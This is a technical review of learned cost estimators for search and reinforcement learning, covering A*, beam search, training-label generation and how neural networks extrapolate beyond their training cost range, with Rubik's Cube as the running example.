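# Learned cost estimators beyond their training range: why they fail and how to detect it

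## Learned cost estimators and their training range

A learned cost estimator is a function, now usually a neural network, that takes a description of a situation and predicts the cost of reaching a goal from there. The cost may be the number of moves in a puzzle, minutes of driving or steps in a chemical synthesis. Search programs use these predictions to decide which possibilities to examine first. Reinforcement learning agents, which learn by trial and error from numerical rewards, use them to choose their next action. *The DeepXube Software Package for Solving Pathfinding Problems with Learned Heuristic Functions* (Agostinelli, 2026) lists applications including puzzles, chemical reaction mechanisms, quantum circuits, cryptography and parking lot layout.

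Developers fit the function to examples, which often leave out the hardest cases because finding their answers takes too much computation. In use, the estimator must then make predictions for states further from the goal than any in its training data. Whether those predictions are useful depends partly on how the estimator was trained and partly on what they are used for.

### States, costs and values

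A *state* is a complete description of the situation at one moment. For Rubik's Cube it is the arrangement of the coloured stickers. An *action* leads from one state to another (a quarter turn of one face, say), and taking action $a$ in state $s$ has a *step cost* $c(s,a)$, which is 1 for every quarter turn. A *goal* is a state, or a set of states, in which the problem counts as solved. The *true cost* $h^*(s)$ is the cost of the cheapest path from $s$ to a goal, and a cost estimator is a trained function $h(s)$ that approximates it. If $T(s,a)$ is the state that action $a$ leads to, the true cost satisfies

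$$h^*(s) = \begin{cases} 0 & \text{if } s \text{ is a goal,} \\ \min_a \left[\, c(s,a) + h^*(T(s,a)) \,\right] & \text{otherwise.} \end{cases}$$

The cheapest way home is one step plus the cheapest way home from the best neighbour.

Search researchers call $h$ a heuristic. Reinforcement learning researchers use a value function $V(s)$, the total reward that an agent can expect from $s$ onwards. For goal-reaching problems, this is the same quantity with the sign reversed. Suppose the agent receives a reward of −1 at every step until it reaches the goal. From a state $d$ steps away, the best total it can collect is $-d$, so $V(s) = -d = -h^*(s)$. *Search on the Replay Buffer* (2019) uses this identity to read distances off a trained agent, and *Optimal Goal-Reaching Reinforcement Learning via Quasimetric Learning* (2023) gives the version for unequal step costs, where the value is the negated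 total cost. Errors also change sign, so a value that is too high corresponds to a cost estimate that is too low, which is a negative *signed error* $h(s) - h^*(s)$.

Many agents also discount future rewards, multiplying a reward $t$ steps ahead by $\gamma^t$, where $\gamma$ is slightly below 1. The value of a state $d$ steps from the goal is then $-(1-\gamma^d)/(1-\gamma)$, which is no longer a plain step count. With $\gamma = 0.99$, the value is about −9.6 for a goal 10 steps away and −63.4 for a goal 100 steps away. *Test-Time Graph Search for Goal-Conditioned Reinforcement Learning* (2025) recovers the step count by inverting the formula: $d = \log_\gamma(1 + (1-\gamma)V)$.

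### How search algorithms use the estimate

Suppose a search has two candidate states, X and Y. It reached X after 3 moves, and $h$ estimates that X is 9 moves from the goal. It reached Y after 8 moves, and $h$ estimates that Y is 5 moves from the goal.

**A\*** keeps its candidates in a queue and scores each by $f = g + h$, where $g$ is the cost of the path so far and $h$ is the estimated cost of the rest. X scores 12 and Y scores 13, so A* takes X first, generates the states one move beyond it and adds them to the queue. It stops when the candidate with the lowest score is a goal. If $h$ is *admissible*, meaning it never exceeds the true remaining cost, the solution is certain to have the lowest possible cost. This is because, until A* stops, the queue always contains a state on a lowest-cost path with a score no higher than that path's cost, so A* takes that state before it accepts a higher-cost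 path.

**Weighted A\*** gives less weight to the cost of the path so far. *Beyond Single-Step Updates* (Hadar, Agostinelli and Shperberg, 2025) writes the score as $f = \lambda g + h$, with $\lambda$ between 0 and 1. At $\lambda = 0.6$, X scores 10.8 and Y scores 9.8, so the search now expands Y before X. The search usually finishes sooner but may return a longer solution. If $h$ is admissible, the solution's cost is at most $1/\lambda$ times the optimum. The puzzle solver DeepCubeA, presented in *Solving the Rubik's Cube with Deep Reinforcement Learning and Search* (Agostinelli, McAleer, Shmakov and colleagues, 2019), uses a version of weighted A\* with $\lambda = 0.6$ for the cube. It expands 10,000 candidates at a time so that graphics processors can evaluate the network on many states in parallel.

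**Greedy best-first search** is the extreme case $\lambda = 0$. It ignores the moves already made and always takes the candidate with the lowest $h$, which is Y in this example. *Neural Network Heuristics for Classical Planning* (Ferber, Helmert and Hoffmann, 2020) uses it in its experiments because nobody can guarantee that a neural network is admissible. Greedy search depends only on the order of the estimates, so it would visit the same states in the same sequence if every estimate were doubled.

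The simplest form of **beam search**, described by Chervov, Khoruzhii and colleagues (2025) in *A Machine Learning Approach That Beats Large Rubik's Cubes*, uses a fixed beam width $W$. At each step it generates all neighbours of the current states, drops duplicates, and keeps the $W$ neighbours with the lowest predictions, until it finds the goal or reaches the step limit. Unlike A*, it keeps no queue, so it cannot return to a state it has dropped unless another path leads there. A wider beam reduces the risk of losing a useful state. When Chervov and colleagues raised $W$ from $2^{12}$ to $2^{24}$ (about 17 million states), average solution length fell by a roughly constant amount with each doubling. A narrow beam depends almost entirely on the model's predictions. *Learning Shortest Paths with Generative Flow Networks* (2026) reports that a differently trained model solves every test case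 of the 2×2×2 cube at $W = 1$, whereas the solver of Chervov and colleagues found no path at the smaller widths.

### Where the training labels come from

To train $h$, a developer needs pairs of a state and a cost, and there are three common ways to get the cost.

One way to get training labels is to solve problems and record the answers. Ferber and colleagues took random walks of 200 steps from the initial state of a planning task and ran an existing planner from each state they reached, with a limit of 30 minutes. For every plan it found, they stored the states along the plan with their remaining costs. The planner used greedy search, so some of these labels exceed the true cost. States that the planner could not solve in time got no label, and presumably many of them had high costs. The method also requires a solver, and Hadar and colleagues point out that many real problems have none.

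Random walks from the goal can produce training data without a solver. Chervov and colleagues start from the solved cube, make random turns, and store each position with the number of turns made. That count is an upper limit on the true cost, since retracing the walk is one way to solve the position. Bettker, Minini and colleagues (2022) prove this in *Understanding Sample Generation Strategies for Learning Heuristic Functions in Classical Planning*.

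The last method computes labels from the estimator's own predictions. It replaces the unknown $h^*$ on the right-hand side of the equation above with the current network, or more often with an older frozen copy of it, $h_{\text{old}}$:

$$h'(s) = \min_a \left[\, c(s,a) + h_{\text{old}}(T(s,a)) \,\right], \qquad h'(\text{goal}) = 0.$$

If the best neighbour of $s$ has a predicted cost of 6 and the step to it costs 1, the label for $s$ is 7. This label is called a *bootstrapped target*, and DeepCubeA learned from such targets on scrambled puzzles. States next to the goal get correct labels first, because the goal's cost is known to be zero, and correct values can then spread outwards. Hadar and colleagues stress that only the step cost in each label is exact, and the rest is the network's own estimate. The *Bellman residual* is the gap between $h(s)$ and the lowest value of step cost plus $h$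 of the next state. A developer can compute it without knowing the true cost from any state to the goal.

### The training cost range, and three ways out of it

The *training cost range* is the interval from zero to the highest true cost among the training states,

$$[\,0,\; C_{\max}\,], \qquad C_{\max} = \max_{s \,\in\, \text{training states}} h^*(s),$$

and an *out-of-range state* is one with $h^*(s) > C_{\max}$. The definition uses true costs and not labels, which matters for random walks. A walk of 30 quarter turns may wander back to a position 4 turns from solved, and the label 30 on that position does nothing to widen the range. For labels from a solver that may return overlong plans, the largest label is only an upper limit on $C_{\max}$. In the experiments of Ferber and colleagues it varied a great deal between tasks, from 19 in the smallest case to 414 in the largest.

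An interval also doesn't show how thinly the training data may cover it. Rubik's Cube is a good example because its full cost distribution is nearly known. *God's Number is 26 in the Quarter-Turn Metric* (Rokicki and Davidson, 2014) shows that none of the cube's roughly $4.3 \times 10^{19}$ positions needs more than 26 quarter turns to solve, counting a half turn as two. There are 12 positions one turn from solved and 93,840 at five turns. Most positions are at 20 or 21 turns. The counts then fall sharply, to perhaps 150,000 positions at 24 turns, two known positions and their rotations at 25, and one position and its rotations at 26. By these counts, an estimator trained only on positions within 18 turns of solved would be out of range on more than 99% of cubes drawn at random, even though 18 is more than two thirds of the maximum.

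The simplest way to take an estimator outside its training range is to test it on states farther from the goal than those in training, while keeping the puzzle's rules, goal and size the same. Bettker and colleagues describe how this happens when a developer caps the length of the walks that generate training data. If the cap is below the distance to the farthest state, part of the state space never appears in training. New start states alone do not have this effect. Ferber and colleagues tested on states that were absent from training, but they generated them with the same kind of random walk, so there is no particular reason to expect those states to have higher costs.

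Planning researchers often train an estimator on small tasks of a domain and test it on larger ones, a practice Bettker and colleagues contrast with their own. The larger tasks can have costs beyond the training range, as happens with sliding-tile puzzles. According to Agostinelli and colleagues, no position of the 15 puzzle (a 4×4 board) needs more than 80 moves, while their test positions of the 24 puzzle (5×5) needed 89.4 moves on average. Even a network trained on the exact cost of every 15-puzzle position would therefore be out of range on a typical 24 puzzle. Many reports of success on big puzzles do not test whether a network trained on smaller puzzles works on larger ones. Agostinelli and colleagues trained a separate network for each puzzle, and Chervov and colleagues trained new networks for the 4×4×4 and 5×5×5 cubes.

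Longer horizons arise when the goal also varies and the estimator takes a pair, $h(s, g)$. Myers, Ji and Eysenbach (2025), in *Horizon Generalization in Reinforcement Learning*, study agents that train on start and goal pairs closer together than some threshold and then face pairs further apart. They assume that the short pairs cover the whole state space, so a distant pair combines familiar states in a new way. A driver who has made every ten-minute trip in a city faces a similar problem when judging a trip from one end to the other.

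### High cost is not unfamiliar input

Leaving the cost range overlaps with *input shift*, the general machine learning problem of inputs that do not resemble the training data, but either can occur without the other.

DeepCubeA's network receives a cube as 324 numbers, six for each of the 54 stickers. In each group of six, the entry for the sticker's colour is 1 and the others are 0. The input contains exactly 54 ones whether the cube is 5 or 25 turns from solved, and no entry records that distance. The patterns of ones differ, but a pattern's absence from training doesn't indicate that the cube is far from solved, because almost every cube is absent from training. DeepCubeA's ten billion training examples cover at most one position in four billion.

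An input can also differ from the training data while its true cost stays within the training range. Swapping the codes for red and blue throughout turns the solved cube into a vector that the network has never received, but its true cost is still zero. A 24 puzzle two moves from completion also has a low cost, but its input has 625 numbers, while the 15 puzzle's has 256. Larger instances usually have both a new input format and a higher cost, so an estimator's failure on them does not alone show which change caused it. Deeper states of the same puzzle isolate the effect of cost far better.

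### Trusted for what?

For an out-of-range state, one may want three different things from the prediction.

The first is the number itself. A* adds $h$ to the cost of the path so far, so an error of five moves counts for as much as five real moves. Anyone who uses the prediction to budget time or fuel also needs the number. For both uses, the relevant measure is the signed error.

Greedy and beam search can work with inaccurate cost estimates as long as the estimates put states in the right order. *Ranking accuracy* measures how often the estimator orders two states correctly by true cost. Agostinelli and colleagues found that, during training, DeepCubeA's estimates were less accurate for cubes further from the goal but still ordered the groups of cubes correctly by difficulty. Some researchers therefore train estimators directly on the order, without requiring the estimates to match true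 costs.

A guarantee is the most demanding of the three, since the proof behind A* requires $h(s) \le h^*(s)$ at every state, and good average accuracy is not enough. Agostinelli and colleagues compared DeepCubeA's predictions with true costs for 100,000 cubes scrambled between 1 and 30 times. The average overestimate was 0.24 moves, and only 2.6% of the predictions were too high by more than one move. These results are excellent, but about a third of the predictions were too high by some amount, so the guarantee does not hold even on scrambles of the kind used in training. In *Learning Admissible Heuristics for A\**, Futuhi and Sturtevant (2025) criticize recent deep learning methods for often disregarding admissibility and offering limited guarantees beyond the training data. *Learning Empirically Admissible Neural Heuristics for Combinatorial Search* (2026) likewise finds that strict admissibility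 has received little attention.

None of the weaker properties guarantees the others. An estimator that returns exactly twice the true cost ranks every pair of states correctly, but it is inadmissible and wrong by 100% everywhere except at the goal. An estimator that returns zero for every state is admissible but gives a search no guidance.

Solving a problem does not establish any of the three either. DeepCubeA found shortest solutions for all three known cube positions at distance 26. Its training scrambles were up to 30 turns long and could have produced those positions, but its ten billion random examples almost certainly included none of them, because the cube has $4.3 \times 10^{19}$ positions. The estimator and the search produced the result together, and the search generated about 5.3 million nodes per position, so it had considerable room to compensate for a poor estimate at the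 start.

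## What a fitted network predicts where it has no data

A common way to fit a cost estimator is to adjust the network's weights to minimise its mean squared error, the average of $(h(s) - y)^2$ over training states $s$ with labels $y$. This objective determines what a perfectly fitted network would predict on the training states. On all other states, the prediction depends on the network's architecture and on how training changed its weights. Researchers have documented some networks whose predictions continue in a straight line and others whose predictions fall back towards the average label.

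### What the training objective determines

Consider a state $s$ that appears in the data with several labels, as happens when random walks of different lengths end at the same position. Call the mean of those labels $m(s)$. For any prediction $p$, write $p - y$ as $(p - m(s)) + (m(s) - y)$ and square it. The cross term averages to zero, because labels above their mean cancel labels below it, which leaves

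$$\mathbb{E}\left[(p-y)^2 \mid s\right] = (p - m(s))^2 + \mathrm{Var}(y \mid s).$$

Only the first term depends on $p$, and it is smallest at $p = m(s)$. Squared-error training therefore pushes the prediction toward the *conditional mean*, the average label given the state. If half the walks that end at a position took 4 turns and half took 10, the best prediction is 7, even though the position is at most 4 turns from solved.

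On training states, the ideal prediction is an average of training labels, so it never exceeds the highest one, though a real network may go slightly over because its fit is imperfect. Away from the training states there is no such limit. If a function $g$ equals zero on every training state, the estimators $h$ and $h + g$ have the same training error, however large $g$ is elsewhere. Two networks can therefore fit the data equally well even if one predicts 20 for an unseen state and the other predicts 200.

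A regression tree sorts an input through a series of yes-or-no questions until it reaches a leaf, then returns the average label of the training examples in that leaf. Even an input unlike anything in training ends in some leaf, so the prediction can never exceed the highest training label. A random forest averages the outputs of many such trees and has the same limit. A neural network usually ends in a weighted sum, which can take any value unless the designer caps the output.

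### Continuing in a straight line

A feedforward network passes its input through a series of layers. Each unit takes a weighted sum of the previous layer's outputs and applies a simple function called the *activation*. A popular choice is ReLU, $\max(0, z)$, which replaces negative sums with zero and leaves positive sums unchanged. Each ReLU unit is straight except for one bend, so the whole network is a function made of finitely many linear pieces. As the input moves outward in any fixed direction, the output eventually follows a straight line.

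It could still bend many times between the last training example and that final piece. Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2020), in *How Neural Networks Extrapolate*, studied how soon the bending stops. Their Theorem 1 takes a trained network $f$ and a direction $v$ from the origin, and considers inputs $tv$ for larger and larger $t$. For any step $\delta > 0$,

$$\frac{f((t+\delta)v) - f(tv)}{\delta} \;\to\; \beta_v \quad \text{as } t \to \infty,$$

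where the slope $\beta_v$ is a constant that depends on the training data and the direction. The slope comes within $\epsilon$ of its limit at a distance of order $1/\epsilon$, so halving the tolerance roughly doubles the distance required.

The theorem covers two-layer ReLU networks trained with squared error in the *neural tangent kernel regime*. This is an idealisation in which the network is infinitely wide, its random starting weights have a particular scale, and gradient descent takes infinitely small steps. Under these conditions the trained network is equivalent to kernel regression, whose solution has an exact formula. No real network meets these conditions, so the experiments matter as much as the proof.

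Xu and colleagues trained networks with two or four layers on simple nonlinear functions of one, two or eight variables, in more than 2,000 combinations of data and training settings. For each network, they picked 5,000 random directions, recorded 100 predictions along each, starting at the edge of the training region, and fitted a straight line to them. The $R^2$ of these fits, which is 1 when the predictions lie exactly on a line, was always above 0.99 according to the main text, and above 0.99 in more than 96% of cases according to the appendix. Either way, the predictions along each direction became almost perfectly linear soon after leaving the training region.

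A high $R^2$ here shows only that the predictions follow a line, which may be the wrong one. The same networks predicted badly outside the training region when the true function was a quadratic, a cosine or a square root. They did well on linear functions, provided the training data covered all directions. Graph networks whose structure matches a shortest-path calculation also did well on larger graphs. Linear extrapolation therefore works for a cost estimator if the true cost keeps rising at the rate it had at the edge of the training data.

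### Falling back to the average

In *Deep Neural Networks Tend To Extrapolate Predictably*, Kang, Setlur and colleagues (2023) found that the predictions of networks that process images and text instead moved towards a constant as inputs became less like the training data. The constant was close to the best prediction one could make knowing the training labels but not the input. Under squared error, that best prediction is the mean training label, which follows from the derivation above with the state left out.

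Their tests covered eight datasets, with shifts such as blurred photographs, sketches in place of photographs, and reviews by new users. They measured the size of each shift by training a simple classifier to tell the new inputs from the training inputs. A score of 0.5 means the classifier could not separate them, and 1 means it separated them perfectly. The predictions came closer to the constant as the score increased.

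Two of the eight datasets had continuous labels. One used photographs to estimate people's ages, with blurred photographs for testing. The other used skin images, with training and test patients from different countries. Kang and colleagues trained each model five times and plotted the results without tabulating them. The trend is the same as elsewhere, but these networks predicted a spread as well as a mean, and the plotted distance combines the two. A network that only became less certain would also have moved closer to the constant, so the plots are weak evidence about the predicted ages.

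A clearer numerical example is a network trained with squared error to predict rewards. Given a photograph from one of ten classes, it estimated the reward for naming each class, which was +1 if correct and −4 if wrong, and for abstaining, which was always 0. If the photograph is ignored, the expected reward for naming any class is $(1 - 9 \times 4)/10 = -3.5$. As the researchers added noise to photographs of cars, the predicted rewards approached −3.5 for every class and 0 for abstaining, and the program abstained more often. The fallback was useful in this task because it happened to favour abstaining, the safe choice.

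Kang and colleagues trace the effect to the later layers. Each layer multiplies its incoming features by a matrix of weights and adds constants called biases. Features from unfamiliar inputs line up less well with the weights than features from training inputs do, so the product is smaller. This shrinkage accumulates from layer to layer until the output consists mostly of biases. When the researchers set the features in a late layer to zero, the remaining output was close to the best constant. They measured the shrinking features in two small image networks and a much larger one. Their proofs cover only ReLU networks that sort inputs into two classes, and do not extend to regression.

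There are exceptions. Inputs designed to fool a digit classifier produced larger features than normal digits and moved its predictions away from the constant. Impulse noise, which scatters extreme pixel values over a photograph, also made the age network's features larger and its predicted ages higher. Kang and colleagues suspect that the network had learned to treat uneven texture as wrinkles. If that's correct, an unfamiliar input that exaggerates a learned cue can raise a prediction instead of moving it back toward the average.

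These experiments all shift the inputs while leaving the labels roughly unchanged. Blurring a photograph, for example, does not change the age of the person in it. Kang and colleagues warn that their distance measure is only informative when the datasets have similar label distributions, and they did not test inputs whose correct labels lie above the training range. The experiments suggest what could happen when an out-of-range state has unfamiliar features, but they do not measure how often out-of-range states have such features.

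### One input, several answers

Suppose the true cost is $x^2$ and the training inputs are spread evenly over $[-3, 3]$. At $x = 6$, the true cost is 36, but the highest training label is 9.

At the edge of the data the curve has slope $2 \times 3 = 6$. A straight line from there follows $6x - 9$ and gives 27 at $x = 6$. The mean training label is

$$\frac{1}{6}\int_{-3}^{3} x^2\,dx = 3,$$

so a complete fallback to the average gives 3. For a tree whose last leaf covers inputs from 2.5 to 3, the answer is the average of $x^2$ over that interval, about 7.6.

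In *Exactness at Inference*, Rocha, Dutra and colleagues (2026) trained networks with 64 hidden units on the same curve. Their ReLU network continued roughly along the line. A network of sigmoid units, whose outputs flatten at both ends, levelled off near 20 on one side and 23 on the other.

| Behaviour beyond the data | Prediction at $x = 6$ | Signed error |
|---|---|---|
| Straight-line continuation | 27 | −9 |
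| Levelling off (sigmoid network) | about 20 to 23 | about −16 to −13 |
| Regression tree, last leaf from 2.5 to 3 | about 7.6 | about −28 |
| Fallback to the mean label | 3 | −33 |

*Why Cannot Neural Networks Master Extrapolation?* (2025) gives an informal proposition that sigmoid networks approach a constant exponentially fast near the border of the training domain. The measured sigmoid network did flatten, but only after its output had climbed from 9 at the border to more than 18, so the proposition, read literally, puts the flattening too early.

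Rocha and colleagues also tested GELU, a smooth relative of ReLU that is standard in language models. Although a single GELU unit flattens on one side, 14 of the 15 networks they trained rose on both sides, because fitting a symmetric curve takes some units that rise to the left and others that rise to the right. At $x = 200$ the prediction was about 1,100, while the true value was 40,000.

The four behaviours also rank states differently. The straight line gives 15 at $x = 4$ and 27 at $x = 6$, so it underestimates both costs but ranks them correctly. The tree returns 7.6 for both and for every larger $x$, which creates a plateau. A complete fallback to the mean is worse, because it assigns 3 to both states while a well-fitted network assigns 4 to $x = 2$. A greedy search would then choose either of the two expensive states over the much cheaper one at $x = 2$.

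Every row of the table has a negative error, but straight-line continuation underestimates there only because the true cost accelerates. If the true cost were $\sqrt{x}$ and the data covered inputs from 0 to 9, a straight line from the edge of the data would give 7.5 at $x = 36$, where the true cost is 6. Linear continuation overestimates a cost whose growth slows, so it does not guarantee in general that an estimator will be admissible.

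### Whether the two results conflict

Both results can hold for one network because they involve different changes to the input. Xu and colleagues moved inputs outwards along a fixed direction, which makes the numbers in the input larger. Kang and colleagues mostly changed the pattern in the input, and their proofs only cover input vectors of length at most 1. Ignoring biases, a ReLU network doubles its output whenever its input doubles, because $\max(0, 2z) = 2\max(0, z)$ in every layer. An unfamiliar pattern may produce a small output because it lines up poorly with the weights, but the output grows linearly again when that pattern is multiplied by a large enough number.

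Architecture also affects what a network predicts outside its training data. *Just One Layer Norm Guarantees Stable Extrapolation* (Ziomek, Whittle and Osborne, 2025) compared networks trained on identical data that differed only in layer normalisation, which rescales the values in a layer to a standard mean and spread. On a sine wave, a straight line and a parabola, the plain ReLU network continued the trend at the edge of the data, while the predictions of networks with one normalisation step soon levelled off, wherever the step was placed.

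The theorems cover the predictions of infinitely wide networks, averaged over random starting weights. Without normalisation, some training sets lead to predictions that grow without limit, but with at least one normalisation step, predictions stay below a finite bound for every training set. The bound grows with the number of training examples and may be very loose, so predictions could still be far from the mean label or above the highest one. Levelling off isn't necessarily an improvement, because when the true function is a straight line, the network without normalisation continues it correctly.

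Rocha and colleagues describe both outcomes and propose conditions for each. They say that networks diverge when they have unlimited outputs, no normalisation and few input variables, and they attribute the fallback to a constant to limited outputs, normalisation and many input variables. Their own experiments support only the claim about divergence. For the claim about the fallback they rely on Kang and colleagues, whose results do not fully fit it. Kang and colleagues saw the same shrinking features in networks without normalisation, and their reward network fell back to a constant although its outputs were not probabilities. Neither limited outputs nor normalisation can therefore be necessary for the fallback.

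The remaining factor is the dimension of the input, which is hard to separate from the kind of shift. The straightness test used at most eight variables and increased their values, whereas the photographs had hundreds or thousands of pixels and the researchers blurred or replaced them. There is good evidence that both behaviours occur, but much less about where one changes to the other. Rocha and colleagues call their wider criterion for extrapolation an argument, not a theorem. They rightly point out that when a network predicts a constant, the plausible mid-range number attracts less suspicion than an absurdly large one would.

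### Expensive states that look ordinary

Both theories describe what happens as an input moves away from the training inputs, but an out-of-range state need not be an unusual input.

The linear theorem does not describe how DeepCubeA's estimates change from an easy Rubik's Cube position to a hard one. DeepCubeA's input vectors all contain 54 ones, so they have the same length, and no legal position lies further out than another along the same direction. Doubling a vector, for example, does not produce a legal position. The theorem is more relevant where the input contains quantities that grow with the cost, such as map coordinates or the number of parcels still to deliver.

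A network falls back to the average only when a state's features are unfamiliar, and a hard cube's features may not be. The network converts each state into internal features $\phi(s)$ and computes its prediction from them, so states with the same features get the same prediction. Under squared error, the best prediction is the conditional mean given the features, $\mathbb{E}[y \mid \phi(s)]$. Suppose a cube 22 turns from solved produces the same features as training cubes labelled 16, 17 and 18 in equal numbers. The best prediction for those features is 17, so the harder cube also gets 17. This error of −5 does not require the network to behave unusually outside its training data.

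These studies leave open how often this happens in pathfinding, but work in other fields has measured the mismatch between inputs and labels. *TabularMath* (2026) uses tables built from school mathematics problems in which the numbers vary and a program computes each answer. The test questions are those with the highest answers. With training tables of up to 128 rows, 96.2% of test questions had an answer above every training answer. Yet in 82.3% of test questions, on average, every input number lay within its training range. In 33 of the 100 problem families, this was true of every test question.

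For example, if both factors run from 1 to 10 but the training products stop at 50, then $9 \times 9 = 81$ is out of range even though both factors are within their training ranges. Checking each factor separately would miss that the combination is new. The inputs still contain all the information needed to find the answer. PySR, a program that searches for a formula to fit the data, answered 76.5% of the high-answer questions correctly when the inputs were within range and 69.8% when they were not.

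Chemists face the same problem when they look for molecules with record properties. *BOOM* (2025), a benchmark for predicting molecular properties, tests models on held-out molecules with extreme property values, rather than on a held-out region of chemical structures. *S1-Omni* (2026), which presents a scientific model of the same name, reports that many of the model's predictions on these tests shifted towards the centre of the training distribution, overestimating low values and underestimating high ones. For some properties the model also ranked the extreme molecules incorrectly, despite a low average error.

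Not every property showed this contraction. Predictions of heat capacity and vibrational energy stayed close to the true values at the extremes, perhaps because both quantities roughly add up over the parts of a molecule. For the spatial extent of the electrons, *S1-Omni* preserved the order but underestimated the highest values. A cost estimator with the same errors could still guide a greedy search, which depends only on the order, but would be useless for setting a budget.

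Some of the contraction may come from how the network turns features into a number. *Achieving Robust Extrapolation in Materials Property Prediction via Decoupled Transfer Learning* (2026) compares two ways of predicting a material's formation energy, with training values between −1.7 and 0.1 electronvolts per atom. A network trained end to end, as a single unit, produced predictions clustered near that range. Simple regression models applied to previously learned features predicted values well beyond it, and the root-mean-square error fell from 0.378 to 0.205. End-to-end training does not always produce such clustering, since the ReLU networks that fitted $x^2$ were also trained that way and predicted values far above their highest label. The researchers' view that clustering is characteristic of deep networks trained end to end is therefore too broad.

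## Upper limits set by training labels and output format

A cost estimator can also underestimate the true cost because its training labels or output format limit how high its estimates can go. Developers set these limits before training, when they choose the length of the random walks, the number of output categories, the discount factor for future rewards, or the solver's time limit per problem.

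### Labels from random walks

Suppose a developer generates labels with random walks from the goal whose lengths are spread evenly from 1 to a limit $K$. Let $P_k(s)$ be the probability that a walk is at state $s$ after $k$ moves. Under squared error, the best prediction for $s$ is the average label,

$$m(s) = \frac{\sum_{k=1}^{K} k\,P_k(s)}{\sum_{k=1}^{K} P_k(s)}.$$

A walk needs at least $h^*(s)$ moves to reach $s$, so every label for $s$ lies between $h^*(s)$ and the walk limit $K$. For any state that the walks reach, the ideal prediction therefore never underestimates $h^*(s)$ and never exceeds $K$. If $h^*(s) > K$, no walk reaches $s$, and the prediction depends entirely on how the network extrapolates.

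Labels can be uninformative even within the limit. A walk is *well mixed* once it is about equally likely to be at any state, and from then on the number of moves says little about the distance to the goal. Suppose a far cube position is equally likely after any number of moves from 20 to 26, and the walk limit is 26. The best prediction is the average of those numbers, 23. If the developer raises the limit to 100, the labels run from 20 to 100 and the best prediction becomes 60. The position's true cost has not changed, and the longer walks have added no information about it. (A given cube position is reachable only in an even or only in an odd number of quarter turns, but the averages come out the same.)

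The longer walks also make the labels noisier. In this example, their standard deviation rises from 2 to about 23, so the network needs more than 130 times as many examples to learn the average equally well. A second position, reachable only from move 24 onwards, would have an average label of 25 under the lower limit and 62 under the higher one. Under both limits, the two positions stay in the right order, but their average labels differ by only 2, while their true costs differ by 4. Under the higher limit, that difference of 2 is very small compared with the noise.

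Douglas and Fraser-Taliente (2025), in *Diffusion Models for Cayley Graphs*, describe the same trade-off for Cayley graphs, which are networks of positions and moves such as those of Rubik's Cube. Walks must be longer than the greatest distance in the graph to explore all of it, but overlong walks waste training on a nearly uniform distribution. For the cube, where the greatest distance is 26, they used walks of 30 moves. Their network estimates how to reverse a random walk from a given step number, rather than predicting a cost. The walk limit still affects the result, because a search that starts at step 30 favours paths that use all 30 moves. Correcting for this doubled the running time but shortened the average solution only from 21.15 to 21.11 moves. The improvement was small partly because the search also looked for matches with stored positions near the solved cube.

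A search can tolerate inflated labels if they rise with the true cost. Douglas and Fraser-Taliente consider this plausible for the expected length of a walk. But Chervov, Obozov and colleagues (2025) argue in *CayleyPy RL* that the walk-based distance does not always rise with the true distance, even when it is calculated exactly rather than sampled. It depends on the number of routes to a state as well as the length of the shortest one. A state 6 moves away with many routes can have a lower average label than a state 5 moves away with a single short route, because most walks reach the closer state by a detour.

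More data cannot correct this, because a network trained on unlimited random walks converges on $m(s)$, not $h^*(s)$. Chervov and colleagues connect this to their finding that extra walks sometimes stopped improving the model. The effect was stronger than on Rubik's Cube in puzzles where each move shifts a row of $n$ items one place left or right, or swaps the first two. In these puzzles the greatest distance grows roughly as $n^2/2$, while the number of moves a walk needs to mix grows at least as fast as $n^3$. For large $n$, limiting walks to about the greatest distance therefore stops them long before they mix, while walks long enough to mix produce labels far above any true cost.

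*CayleyPy RL* uses two partial remedies. Its walks avoid returning to recently visited states, which brings the number of moves closer to the true distance. After training on walk lengths, the network continues on bootstrapped targets, with a cap on each:

$$\text{target}(s) = \min\{\,k,\ \max\{0,\ 1 + \min_{t} h(t)\}\,\},$$

where $t$ ranges over the neighbours of $s$ and $k$ is the step at which the walk reached $s$. The cap is sound because $k$ is an upper limit on the true cost. It removes some overestimates, but no target can exceed the walk limit.

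### Walk limits on the larger cubes

In their earlier work on Rubik's Cubes, Chervov and colleagues limited training walks to 26 moves for the 3×3×3 cube, 45 for the 4×4×4 and 65 for the 5×5×5. They say they did not investigate how this limit affects the solver. On 19 scrambles of the 5×5×5 cube, their solutions averaged 92.16 moves, about 27 more than the longest training walk. This result does not establish that the networks guided the search from far outside their training range.

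The length of a solution is an upper limit on the true cost. The 5×5×5 figure is based on the best solution from 69 separately trained networks for each scramble, and combining networks shortened the average by up to 8 moves compared with the best single network. On the 4×4×4 cube, widening the beam from $2^{20}$ to $2^{24}$ also cut one network's average from 55.3 to 50.6 moves. The true costs of the 5×5×5 scrambles could therefore be well below 92.

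A simple count gives a lower limit. The 5×5×5 cube has five layers along each of three axes, and each layer turns in two directions, which makes 30 moves. There are at most $30^n$ sequences of $n$ moves, and they must reach about $1.2 \times 10^{74}$ positions, so

$$n \ \ge\ \frac{\log(1.2 \times 10^{74})}{\log 30} \approx 50.2.$$

Some positions therefore need at least 51 moves, and at most about 2% of positions lie within 49 moves. The true move counts are probably higher, because many sequences lead to the same position, such as turning two parallel layers in either order. If the test scrambles resemble random positions, their true costs lie between about 50 and 92, a range that includes the walk limit of 65.

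The training cost range is uncertain too, because $C_{\max}$ depends on true costs and may be below the walk limit. A scramble with a true cost of 60 could be out of range even though 60 is below the limit. Training the same networks with different walk limits, such as 50, 65 and 90, would at least show whether the limit affects solution length.

For the 4×4×4 cube, the excess is much smaller. The best solutions from 29 networks averaged 46.51 moves, compared with a walk limit of 45 and a conjectured greatest distance of 48. If the conjecture is correct, at most three distances (46, 47 and 48) lie beyond the walk limit, although the training positions may again have had lower true costs than their labels.

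*Learning Shortest Paths with Generative Flow Networks* includes a puzzle whose true costs are easy to calculate. The player sorts a row of items by swapping neighbours. The true cost is the number of pairs in the wrong order, which averages 95 for 20 items in random order. After training on walks of 50 moves, a model that always took its most probable move found a shortest solution for all 500 test arrangements.

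The result shows that a walk limit need not restrict which moves a model chooses. It is weaker evidence about cost estimates, because this model predicts the probability of each move and makes no cost prediction that the labels could limit. The puzzle also has a simple local rule, which is to swap any neighbouring pair in the wrong order. In the same study, a 4×4×4 cube model trained on walks of 30 moves found solutions averaging more than 50 moves, but the true costs are again unknown.

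### Outputs with a highest value

Some estimators divide the possible costs into bins and predict a probability for each. If bin $i$ stands for cost $b_i$ and has probability $p_i$, the predicted cost is usually the average

$$h(s) = \sum_i p_i\, b_i,$$

which cannot exceed the cost of the highest bin. The network's internal features might continue to change as states become harder, but the output has nowhere higher to go.

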